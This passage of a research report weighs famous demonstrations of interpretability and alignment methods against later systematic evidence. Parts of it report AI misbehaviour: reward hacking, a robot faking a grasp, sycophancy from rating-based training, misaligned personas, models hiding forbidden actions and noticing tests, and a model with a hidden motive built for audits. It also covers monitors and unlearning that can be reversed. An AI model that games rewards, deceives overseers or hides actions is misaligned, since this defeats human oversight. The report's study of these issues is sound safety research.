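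The first experiment includes a rare comparison of hand-picked and random examples. People did slightly better on feature maps chosen for being easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor concern. This may understate the problem, since a sample of ten people is too small to rule out a moderate difference. The test photographs also came from the extremes of each feature map's range, where even a random direction in BERT had seemed to have a theme. And the task measured whether people could use the pictures, not what they would conclude about the whole method after seeing only good examples.

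In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made the task harder. They took a photograph that strongly activated a feature map and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square hiding a different part. Participants had to say which copy activated the feature map more. Someone who knew that the feature map responded to dogs' eyes, for example, should choose the copy with the eyes visible. The team recruited 323 people online, and two of the researchers also took the test.

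| Pictures shown as a guide | Picking the activating photograph | Picking the better covered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Ordinary photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50% on both tasks, so a researcher who tested only the synthetic pictures on the harder task could have reported a gain of 17 percentage points. Comparison with the control group shows that the pictures account for about 7 of those points. People without a guide got the other 10, presumably by assuming that hiding the main object matters more than hiding a patch of sky. Mixing the two kinds of picture, or blurring all but the most important part of a photograph, didn't help noticeably more. Feature visualisations do give people some information, but neither experiment found them better than photographs.

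### Explanations that people rate highly

Asking readers whether an explanation is good takes much less effort than testing what they learned from it. Hase and Bansal did both in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), giving 32 undergraduates explanations of two small models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

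In one kind of test, the students studied 16 examples of the model's answers and predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and tried the new cases again. In the other, they saw a case with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version. In one example, the model had judged "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to be positive, and the altered review replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words. An explanation by LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the model's answer, gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment". Both words remained in the altered review, which suggested, correctly, that the answer would stay the same. Hase and Bansal included as many wrong answers by the model as right ones, so students couldn't succeed by working out the correct answers themselves.

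Explanations significantly improved accuracy in only two of 20 comparisons, which covered five methods, and chance alone would produce about one significant result. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by about 11 percentage points, and a method that compared each case with a similar known one raised accuracy on altered cases by about 10. But most estimates were uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a 5-point improvement.

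The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. A combination of four methods averaged 5.1 on the census data, the second-highest rating, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Across all the ratings, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better with explanations they liked more. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range includes no relationship, but also a strong one, because 5 points per step would add up to about 30 over the whole scale. High ratings may therefore still indicate that an explanation is useful, but the study did not show that they do.

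### Finding flaws that researchers planted

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 flaws in an image-recognition network and tested whether people could find them, which is closer to a safety task than predicting a model's answers. One flaw made the network label most pictures with a smiley sticker as bullfrogs. Another often made it label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. Casper published the predictions about Anthropic's SAE paper a year later.

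The researchers then used nine tools that generate or search for images likely to trigger a given mistake, including several versions of feature visualisation. For each flaw, they made 100 images with each tool and kept the ten that scored best by the tool's own measure. They showed these images to 1,000 people, in groups of 100, and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. One group saw the images from all nine tools together.

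Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best tools did much better, but none led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. There was no convincing evidence that one common version of feature visualisation worked. No tool reliably revealed the flaws triggered by a change in the style of the whole image, such as a wood-grain texture. People did best when they saw the images from all the tools, though not significantly better than with the best single tool.

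It was hard to predict which flaws a tool would reveal. The inventor of one of the better tools could therefore have illustrated a paper with a trigger that the tool reproduced very well, and readers could not have known how it did on other triggers.

An auditor would face a harder problem in two respects. The auditor wouldn't have eight possible answers to choose from, and Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted flaws unusually strongly. But an auditor could also run tests that the participants couldn't, such as adding a fork to a new photograph to see whether the network's output changes. The percentages are best used to compare the tools, not to estimate how many real flaws an auditor would find.

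### Plots that professionals took at face value

The students and online participants had little reason to care whether the model was sound. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who check models for a living. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted incomes, along with one of two popular tools that plot how much each piece of information contributes to a prediction. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average.

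The plots showed a conspicuous spike at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as finding one. They still rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and widely used.

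Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw plots with the labels rearranged so that the least important information appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the real plots, but they were about as confident in the explanations and just as willing to deploy the model. Across both groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

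The deployment ratings don't necessarily show that the plots persuaded anyone. The models were right about 90% of the time, and at least one participant cited such performance figures as a reason to go ahead. People who rely on accuracy figures may give the same rating whatever the plots look like. The first study is better evidence of over-trust, because its participants saw the problem and explained it away. More experienced data scientists accepted the nonsensical plots less often.

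The evidence is mixed on whether letting people experiment prevents such mistakes. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested models that identify concepts that people have names for and then use them to reach an answer. Experts who could only read the concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right about 70% of the time. Experts who could correct a concept and watch the answer change agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time and made more accurate decisions. Among lay people, correcting concepts made everyone agree with the model more, but improved accuracy only for those working with a less accurate model. Users of Golden Gate Claude could also experiment, but given these results, doing so may not have made them better judges of the method.

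### Displays of a language model's activations

These experiments all used older kinds of model or explanation. The closest recent study is *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), in which 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. The researchers had made difference-in-means vectors for eight traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, in a small Llama model. About half the participants saw a colourful circular chart of the chatbot's personality, as predicted from their instructions using these vectors. Everyone then talked to their chatbot for ten minutes and could revise the instructions.

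People who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. Yet they wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and their chatbots had similar predicted traits. They were no more satisfied with the result and no more confident that they could foresee unintended behaviour. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy and the session too short for the chart to make a difference.

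Those who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot afterwards, at 5.60 against 5.13. Karny and colleagues present this as a significant increase (p = 0.042), but the evidence is weak. It was the only significant result among ten comparisons of the questionnaire answers, and ten independent comparisons of random noise would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The group with the chart had also started out slightly more trusting, and its trust didn't rise significantly more than the other group's. The helpfulness ratings are more informative, because people valued the display highly without any measured benefit. Participants predicted the chatbot's traits before seeing the chart, so the experiment didn't test whether the chart improved their predictions.

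Studies of people using SAE features are smaller. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) had five doctoral students explore the features of a model that sorts news articles by topic. The students liked the tool but asked to see whole articles. The short excerpts often left out what had activated a feature, so a user who copied one into the tool might not get the same activation. Some students came to doubt the SAE itself, partly because they couldn't make sense of certain features or reproduce their behaviour. The study is weak evidence because it had only five participants and no comparison group, but it suggests that experts can become more sceptical when they browse a whole dictionary and type in their own tests.

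Other recent studies involve people for different purposes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), three graduate students matched descriptions of 100 features to texts, to check whether a language model could stand in for human judges. In *DimSteer* (2026), 16 people revised drafts using steering sliders and using ordinary prompts, with the same model in both conditions. Participants reported on effort, control and preference. Their answers are a sensible basis for comparing two writing tools, but they don't show whether participants knew how often steering works.

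### Neuroscience, vividness and the feeling of understanding

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982 and found little support for the common idea that vivid information generally sways people more than dull information. Vividness can still be harmful, because a demonstration can shape opinion by being the only evidence people see, even if it is no more persuasive than a table. Participants in a laboratory read whatever the experimenter gives them, whereas many people who heard about the bridge chatbot would never have opened a paper on SAEs.

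In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that a picture of a brain made the text beside it more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined all the results, the image had little or no effect. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, traced the popular belief in this effect, which scientists shared, to two widely cited studies, one of which hadn't tested images at all.

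The study without images, also from 2008, was by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, and its finding has held up better. They gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Some versions added irrelevant neuroscience. One description covered the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how many other people know something you know. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, and the neuroscience version added that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe.

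Adding the irrelevant material made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students. It did not have this effect on 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when the material was added. All three groups still preferred good explanations to bad ones.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea again with 430 people online. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. But in a classroom experiment with 887 science students over 15 years, the average rating of a good explanation, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.83 without neuroscience and only 0.28 with it, while the rating of a bad explanation was −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. The classroom explanations covered only one finding, the curse of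 knowledge, and results varied a lot from year to year.

*Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments and found that neuroscience had a mild effect on people's judgments overall. The effect was stronger for text than for brain images, and stronger when people rated their satisfaction or how well they thought they understood something than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing an argument was. Their actual understanding didn't improve. If the same holds for interpretability, an elegant diagram may affect readers' sense of understanding more than their funding decisions.

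The 322 participants in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found longer explanations more satisfying, although Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length didn't account for the effect of neuroscience. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* reports that people gave neuroscience more credit when it supported what they already thought. Someone who already expects interpretability to make AI safe might likewise give a new circuit diagram more credit.

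This research applies only loosely to interpretability, because the added neuroscience was irrelevant by design, whereas the features in a circuit diagram are the explanation itself. The *illusion of explanatory depth* may be a closer match. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil devised to test for it. People rate how well they understand 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener, then write a step-by-step account of how four of them work and rate their understanding again. The ratings fall because the attempt reveals gaps that people hadn't noticed. People overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or recipes, and researchers have reported the illusion in experts as well as novices.

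*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe a source has given them a deep explanation when the explanation is shallow. Readers of a circuit diagram can test their understanding as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did. Someone who feels they understand how Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme could try to predict what happens if a researcher suppresses the "rabbit" features only at the token just before the last word. The last word stays the same, although the obvious prediction is that it changes.

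### Testing whether chosen examples mislead researchers

None of these experiments showed people a demonstration of an alignment method and asked them to predict its benchmark performance. Few if any participants were alignment researchers or their funders. The claim that demonstrations inflate researchers' and funders' confidence is therefore an inference from other groups, and the evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. Neuroscientists were not swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, but professional data scientists explained away a flaw plainly visible in a plot. The students in the urn game discounted selected evidence too little even though they knew how much evidence it was selected from, which readers of a blog post rarely know.

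A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take ten interpretability methods with benchmark results that nobody has published yet, and write a one-page description of each with three examples. There would be three versions of each page:

- the three best examples, with no mention of how the writer chose them
- the same three examples, with a note that they are the best of 500
- three examples drawn at random, with a note saying so

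Each participant would read one version for each method, forecast how often the method works and whether it beats prompting, and divide an imaginary budget among the ten methods. If selection misleads readers, forecasts based on the first version should be too high. Forecasts based on the second version would show whether stating the denominator is enough to correct this.

In the random version, if a method works in 16.5% of cases, three examples will all be failures 58% of the time. Readers who see three failures might dismiss a method that has some value, so each reader should get a separate random draw of examples, and the researchers should compare the average forecasts. The ten methods should also include several that work well. Otherwise, a reader who distrusts every method would appear to forecast accurately.

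If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting an average difference of 10 points with 80% probability takes about 100 people per version when each person judges one method. If each person judges ten methods, the study needs fewer people, but not ten times fewer, because someone who is too optimistic about one method will probably be too optimistic about the others. There may be too few funders of alignment research to fill even one group, so most participants would have to be researchers. Including some machine learning students would show whether experience in the field improves the forecasts.

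## Which demonstrated methods came into use

An experiment like that could finish in months, because it compares forecasts with benchmark scores. It takes years to learn whether anyone comes to rely on a method, and few famous demonstrations are old enough to have much of a record of use.

People often adopt a method that shares an idea with the one they saw but changes a step, and the changed step may be why it works. For instance, if a company's safety monitor reads a model's activations without using an SAE, the monitor's success is little evidence for SAEs.

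### A backflip learned from 900 comparisons

The demonstration with the best later record is a short video of a simulated one-legged robot doing backflips. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, and normally a programmer has to write a formula for the reward. It's hard to write one for a good backflip, but anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such judgments into a reward. Their method runs three processes side by side:

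1. The robot practises, trying to earn the reward that a second network, the reward model, predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the predicted rewards for the two clips, each added up over the whole clip, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

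$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

A lead of two points therefore corresponds to a probability of 88%.

The robot learned its backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves. Readers of the publicity might not have realized this, because DeepMind (2017) announced that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases and gave the backflip as an example of what the system could learn.

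The backflip video had no score because nobody had a formula for grading backflips. To measure performance, Christiano and colleagues used tasks with a known reward formula, which they hid from the learner and used only for grading. On eight robotics tasks, with 700 human comparisons, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. Human feedback beat ordinary training on the driving game Enduro, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, but on Qbert the system never learned to beat the first level.

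Each human-feedback result came from a single training run, so any one of them may have been lucky or unlucky. Still, the results are much better evidence of reliability than the video, because the seven games came from an earlier paper by other researchers and the team reported failures as well as successes. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's own announcement, also described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

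In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a system on both human preferences and recordings of expert play. The system beat plain imitation of the experts in seven of nine games. The researchers also reported *reward hacking*, in which the system earns a high predicted reward without doing what people wanted.

OpenAI then applied the method to language. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences* (2019), the hired labellers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the original text, so the models learned to copy. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human comparisons outperformed one with 12 billion that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The labellers preferred long summaries, and the models trained on comparisons wrote them as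 long as the limit allowed. Part of these models' advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for length.

InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, brought the method into a commercial product. They first trained GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, then had contractors rank several answers to the same prompt and fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Most of the prompts came from customers, so the comparison tested whether the method was competitive with prompting on something close to the intended task.

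OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its developers in January 2022 and trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way later that year. Other companies adopted the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Wikipedia's *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* lists it among the most widely used ways of training a system on human feedback. Developers of current assistants combine it with related methods that replace the human judge with an AI model or omit the separate reward model, and with training on tasks that a program can check. But OpenAI used the main steps of the 2017 method to train InstructGPT, so the demonstrated technique itself came into use.

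The weakness seen in the grasping robot has also persisted. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. RLHF rewards what people approve of, which is very useful for making an assistant pleasant and obedient, but less so when people can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

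### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower. The edited model placed the tower in Rome, even in sentences worded differently from the one used for the edit. The result suggested that their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), could correct a model's facts without retraining it.

They began by asking where the model keeps a fact. They fed it a statement with the subject's name scrambled, restored the normal activations one place at a time, and noted which restorations brought the right answer back. Restoring certain middle layers at the last token of the name helped most. ROME then edits one weight matrix *W* in such a layer, treating it as a memory that returns an output when given a key:

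$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Here *k*∗ is the key for "Eiffel Tower", and the vector Λ makes the new matrix return the output that leads to "Rome". The matrix *C* summarises the other keys the layer usually receives, and using it keeps changes to other facts small.

Unlike many demonstrations, this one was backed by thousands of other test cases. On a benchmark of invented facts, ROME did better overall than fine-tuning and two earlier editing methods. The new answer became more probable than the old one for 100% of edits, after rounding, and for about 96% of rephrased prompts, so a presenter did not need to search for a good example. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer remained more probable about 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit.

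Later in 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested the consequences of an edit, which the earlier scores had not measured. If a model learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, for instance, it should also change its answer about who Jack's siblings are. Existing methods, including ROME, often failed to make such changes consistently. A simple baseline that left the model unchanged and stated the new fact in the prompt got the best results.

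Later work also cast doubt on the explanation that came with the demonstration. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers where restoring activations helped most were not the layers where editing worked best. The tracing results were almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. ROME's edits could still succeed, but their success wasn't good evidence that Meng and colleagues had found where the model stores facts.

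Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether the edits could correct real mistakes. They collected questions that a model had answered wrongly, applied one edit at a time, and asked the question again. Six editing methods, which scored about 96% on the usual tests, corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors made by the chat version of Llama 2.

They traced most of the gap to two habits in how researchers had tested edits. One is *teacher forcing*, where the tester gives the model the correct beginning of the answer before checking each new token. Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, provided the earlier ones are right. Teacher forcing gives a score of 90%, but a model that has to write the answer alone gets all four right only

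$$0.9^4\approx 66\%$$

of the time. The other habit is cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model goes on to write. Two recent methods, GRACE and WISE, fell furthest mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then added false information. It is arguable how much of that is a failure to learn the fact, but a user would still end up reading the false information.

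ROME held up better than those newer methods. Yang and colleagues used a corrected version of it on three models.

| Test of ROME | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, as in the 2022 benchmark | 97–100% | 84–88% |
| Real questions the model had got wrong | 85–99% | 56–69% |
| The same real questions, rephrased | 74–87% | 41–57% |

The claim that the Eiffel Tower example illustrated, that a small edit to the weights can change one fact, has held up fairly well. But maintaining a real assistant would take many edits, and after 1,000 consecutive edits the methods' average success rate was only about 10%. Developers of assistants mostly handle new facts by giving the model a search tool or training a new version, and no major developer is known to maintain its assistant's facts with ROME. The tracing experiment that preceded the edit has had more influence on practice,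 since interpretability researchers routinely use related methods to look for circuits.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

Methods that replace a fact in a model might also be used to delete one, such as a private address or the recipe for a weapon. Vaidehi Patil and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ROME and other methods, and recovered the "deleted" answer in up to 38% of cases, for instance by reading it from the model's middle layers.

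*Unlearning* tries to remove a whole body of knowledge from a trained model. Its best-known demonstration appeared that October. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft trained the chat version of Llama 2 to forget J. K. Rowling's books in about one hour on a single graphics processor. Given the start of a sentence about Harry's two best friends, the original model could name them, while the altered model continued with a talking cat and a dragon.

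Simply training a model to avoid the next word in the books would damage its grasp of English, because most of those words are ordinary ones. Eldan and Russinovich instead worked out what a model that had never read the books might have written. They trained a copy further on the books, so that it leaned even more towards Harry Potter, and compared its scores for each possible next token with the original's:

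$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}})$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers the scores of only those tokens that the extra training had made more likely. The method also replaces distinctive names with bland ones, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, and then trains the original model to predict the resulting generic tokens.

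"Who's Harry Potter?" included measurements as well as examples. On about 300 prompts designed to bring out knowledge of the Harry Potter books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.29 to 0.007 after unlearning, while its scores on general benchmarks dropped only slightly. The researchers also released the model and invited others to look for any remaining knowledge of the books.

Aengus Lynch and colleagues, including Casper, took up the invitation in 2024. The familiarity score stayed low in their tests too. But the altered model did about as well as the original on question-and-answer tests about Harry Potter, and they used probes to find comparable knowledge in its activations. It had also lost some knowledge of related subjects that it was supposed to keep. The original prompts had measured whether the model would bring up the books when given an opening, not whether it knew what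 was in them.

Other unlearning methods have had similar problems. Jakub Łucki and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous knowledge that a leading method had apparently removed. The same year, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained supposedly unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on the others. The models could hardly have learned the other facts from the retraining, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

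By 2025, some researchers were trying to prevent models from learning dangerous knowledge during training. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, far more than models that had undergone unlearning after training, though they could still use dangerous information provided in the prompt. OpenAI filtered the training data of its open model gpt-oss for similar reasons in 2025. Filtering has the same goal as the Harry Potter demonstration but uses a different technique, and it can't help a developer who discovers the problem after training.

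### Features as tools for investigating models

Reading and steering a model's activations was still mostly a research activity when Golden Gate Claude appeared. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion from shortly after Bricken and colleagues published their one-layer results, researchers with quite different hopes for mechanistic interpretability agreed that it wasn't yet useful for anything outside the field. One wanted more projects that tried to do something useful and compared the results with those of other methods.

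OpenAI's June 2025 study of misaligned personas addressed a more practical problem. Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong car-repair advice, can make it malicious in general. Miles Wang and colleagues used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, then steered the models with the features whose activity had risen most. One of these features is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned model behave better. Its activity could also help predict which fine-tuned models would misbehave.

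The researchers hadn't decided in advance which concept to look for, so an ordinary probe would have been little help. A simpler method related to the SAE method may also work. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported the same month that they had used the difference between average activations to find a direction for this kind of misalignment in a small open model, and that removing that direction largely restored good behaviour.

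Anthropic began using steering in its safety tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model often generated comments that it seemed to be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, it behaved worse in some scenarios. The loss of fluency that hurts steering on AxBench matters less here, because the steered model is only used to show how the ordinary one might act if it treated the situation as real. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Neel Nanda pointed out that a simple difference in activations had worked without any reverse engineering of the model. He also explained why his DeepMind team, which had already cut back its SAE research, was turning to problems where it could measure practical progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes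 this change.

SAEs have remained in use at Anthropic. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes the usual procedure. Researchers find a transcript in which a model does something worrying, look for important features that were active in it, and use those features as probes on other transcripts or as the starting point for an attribution graph. They had used groups of features this way for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests. Investigators therefore use the technique behind Golden Gate Claude to find leads, whereas the public saw it used to control a chatbot.

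The procedure is laborious because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn before training the SAE. A judge model preferred the resulting features to ordinary ones 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. They were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, which often reveal a specific phrase.

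### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic has also tried to spare its investigators the work of interpreting features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. As with SAEs, the training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original, and doesn't directly reward true explanations.

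Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for a general audience, opened with a familiar demonstration in which Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet and the text produced from its activations mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". It then reported results from Anthropic's audits. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, these explanations showed signs 16% of the time that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% for a popular set of programming problems and below 1% for conversations with real users.

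Since the explanations are sometimes wrong, those percentages can't be taken as the true rate of suspicion. The low figure for real conversations is a useful control, because a tool that produced suspicions at random would have produced them there too. But the tool could still be reacting to how artificial the test material looks, whether or not the model has concluded anything from it. Anthropic's researchers say they look for recurring themes rather than trusting single claims, and try to confirm their findings by independent methods.

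A separate experiment did have a known right answer. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and gave an automated auditor the job of finding it without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time with other tools, which included SAEs. If attempts were independent, ten of them at a 13% success rate would find the motive at least once with probability

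$$1-0.87^{10}\approx 75\%$$

compared with 26% at most for the other tools. Real attempts probably aren't independent, and an auditor with ten different answers would still have to work out which one was right. But this is a systematic comparison on something like a safety task, published along with the rabbit, and the tool was already in use for audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

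### Probes in products and the end of a steering service

Companies that monitor deployed models have mostly chosen simpler tools. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that their work had informed the deployment of misuse-detection probes in public versions of Gemini. They had to redesign the probes because earlier kinds failed on long inputs. The same month, Anthropic described a jailbreak defence that combines linear probes with larger classifiers. A probe reuses activations that the model already produces, whereas a second language model would have to process every conversation. Linear probes did not originate with Golden Gate Claude, since researchers had been training them for years before it.

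Goodfire's record is especially informative because the company sold developers the technique it demonstrated, through a steering service that ran on open models such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, from November 2024, Goodfire argued that steering could produce behaviour that prompts could not. It showed a chart in which steering for conciseness at different strengths changed the average length of the answers, and a reply from "Conscious Llama", a steered model that engaged deeply with questions about consciousness. The chart shows that steering had an effect, but Goodfire did not compare it with a prompt asking for, say, fifty words.

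In February 2026, Goodfire announced in a notice at the top of the same post that it had retired its SAE demo and API. The notice gives no reason. Weak demand, high costs or a better product could each explain the retirement, so it doesn't prove that steering failed customers, though a service that many of them depended on would have been harder to retire.

Goodfire still works on reading activations. In an interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell discussed a system at the Japanese internet company Rakuten that detects personal data before it reaches outside providers. In 2025, Goodfire described the system as using probes on SAE features, which makes it a rare commercial use of SAEs, in this case as detectors. Deng and Bissell also discussed why SAE features sometimes do worse at such tasks than classifiers trained on raw activations.

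Goodfire's newer work on cheating, *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), built its probes from the difference between average activations on simple made-up code examples, rather than from SAE features. The probes caught cheating that language models had missed when reading the tested model's written reasoning. Goodfire illustrated the direction with the texts that activated it most, including one about computers designed to do well on speed tests. These texts are a small feature gallery, but the probes were also tested on cheating outside their training data.

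Goodfire has since questioned whether learned features are needed at all. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a recent Qwen model and argued that single neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge could tell texts that activated it from random texts with 95% accuracy, though using random texts makes this a fairly easy test. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who worked on the neuron paper. If neurons turn out to be good units, part of the original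 case for SAEs will have been wrong, regardless of what the bridge feature could do.

### Anthropic sets aside the full explanation

In December 2026, the team that made Golden Gate Claude announced that it was now concentrating on work it expected to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team's main aim had long been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact.

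One reason is that the need has become more urgent. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Another reason is that researchers have found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but are having more success translating its activity into text. Lindsey reports that Anthropic is starting to base its production monitors on these translation tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In May, Anthropic considered its natural language autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, so the monitors presumably use something cheaper or examine only a small share of the activity.

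This is real use by people with a strong interest in catching misbehaviour. The earlier research was also useful, since the same team learned a good deal from SAEs about what activations contain. Kantamneni, whose earlier tests had found little benefit in SAE probes, later helped lead the work on the new tool. But the tool breaks activations down differently, so its success is stronger evidence for reading activations in general than for the dictionaries and diagrams that first made this approach famous.

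### Why these cases give no success rate

The cases in this report were chosen because they are famous, and fame depends partly on what happened later, so the share that led to something useful is not a reliable success rate. Few people would remember the backflip if ChatGPT's training hadn't built on the method it demonstrated. Suppose researchers publish 200 striking demonstrations, and 20 of the methods prove useful. If people remember 15 of those 20 and 15 of the other 180, half of the remembered methods will have succeeded, although the true rate is 10%. The bias can also lower the apparent success rate, since the Harry Potter model is well known partly because other researchers showed that it retained information about the books. Measuring the real rate would require a list of demonstrations that someone drew up before knowing the outcomes, such as every method shown with a vivid example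 at one conference.

| Demonstration | Claim it showed | Measurements at the time | Later result | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
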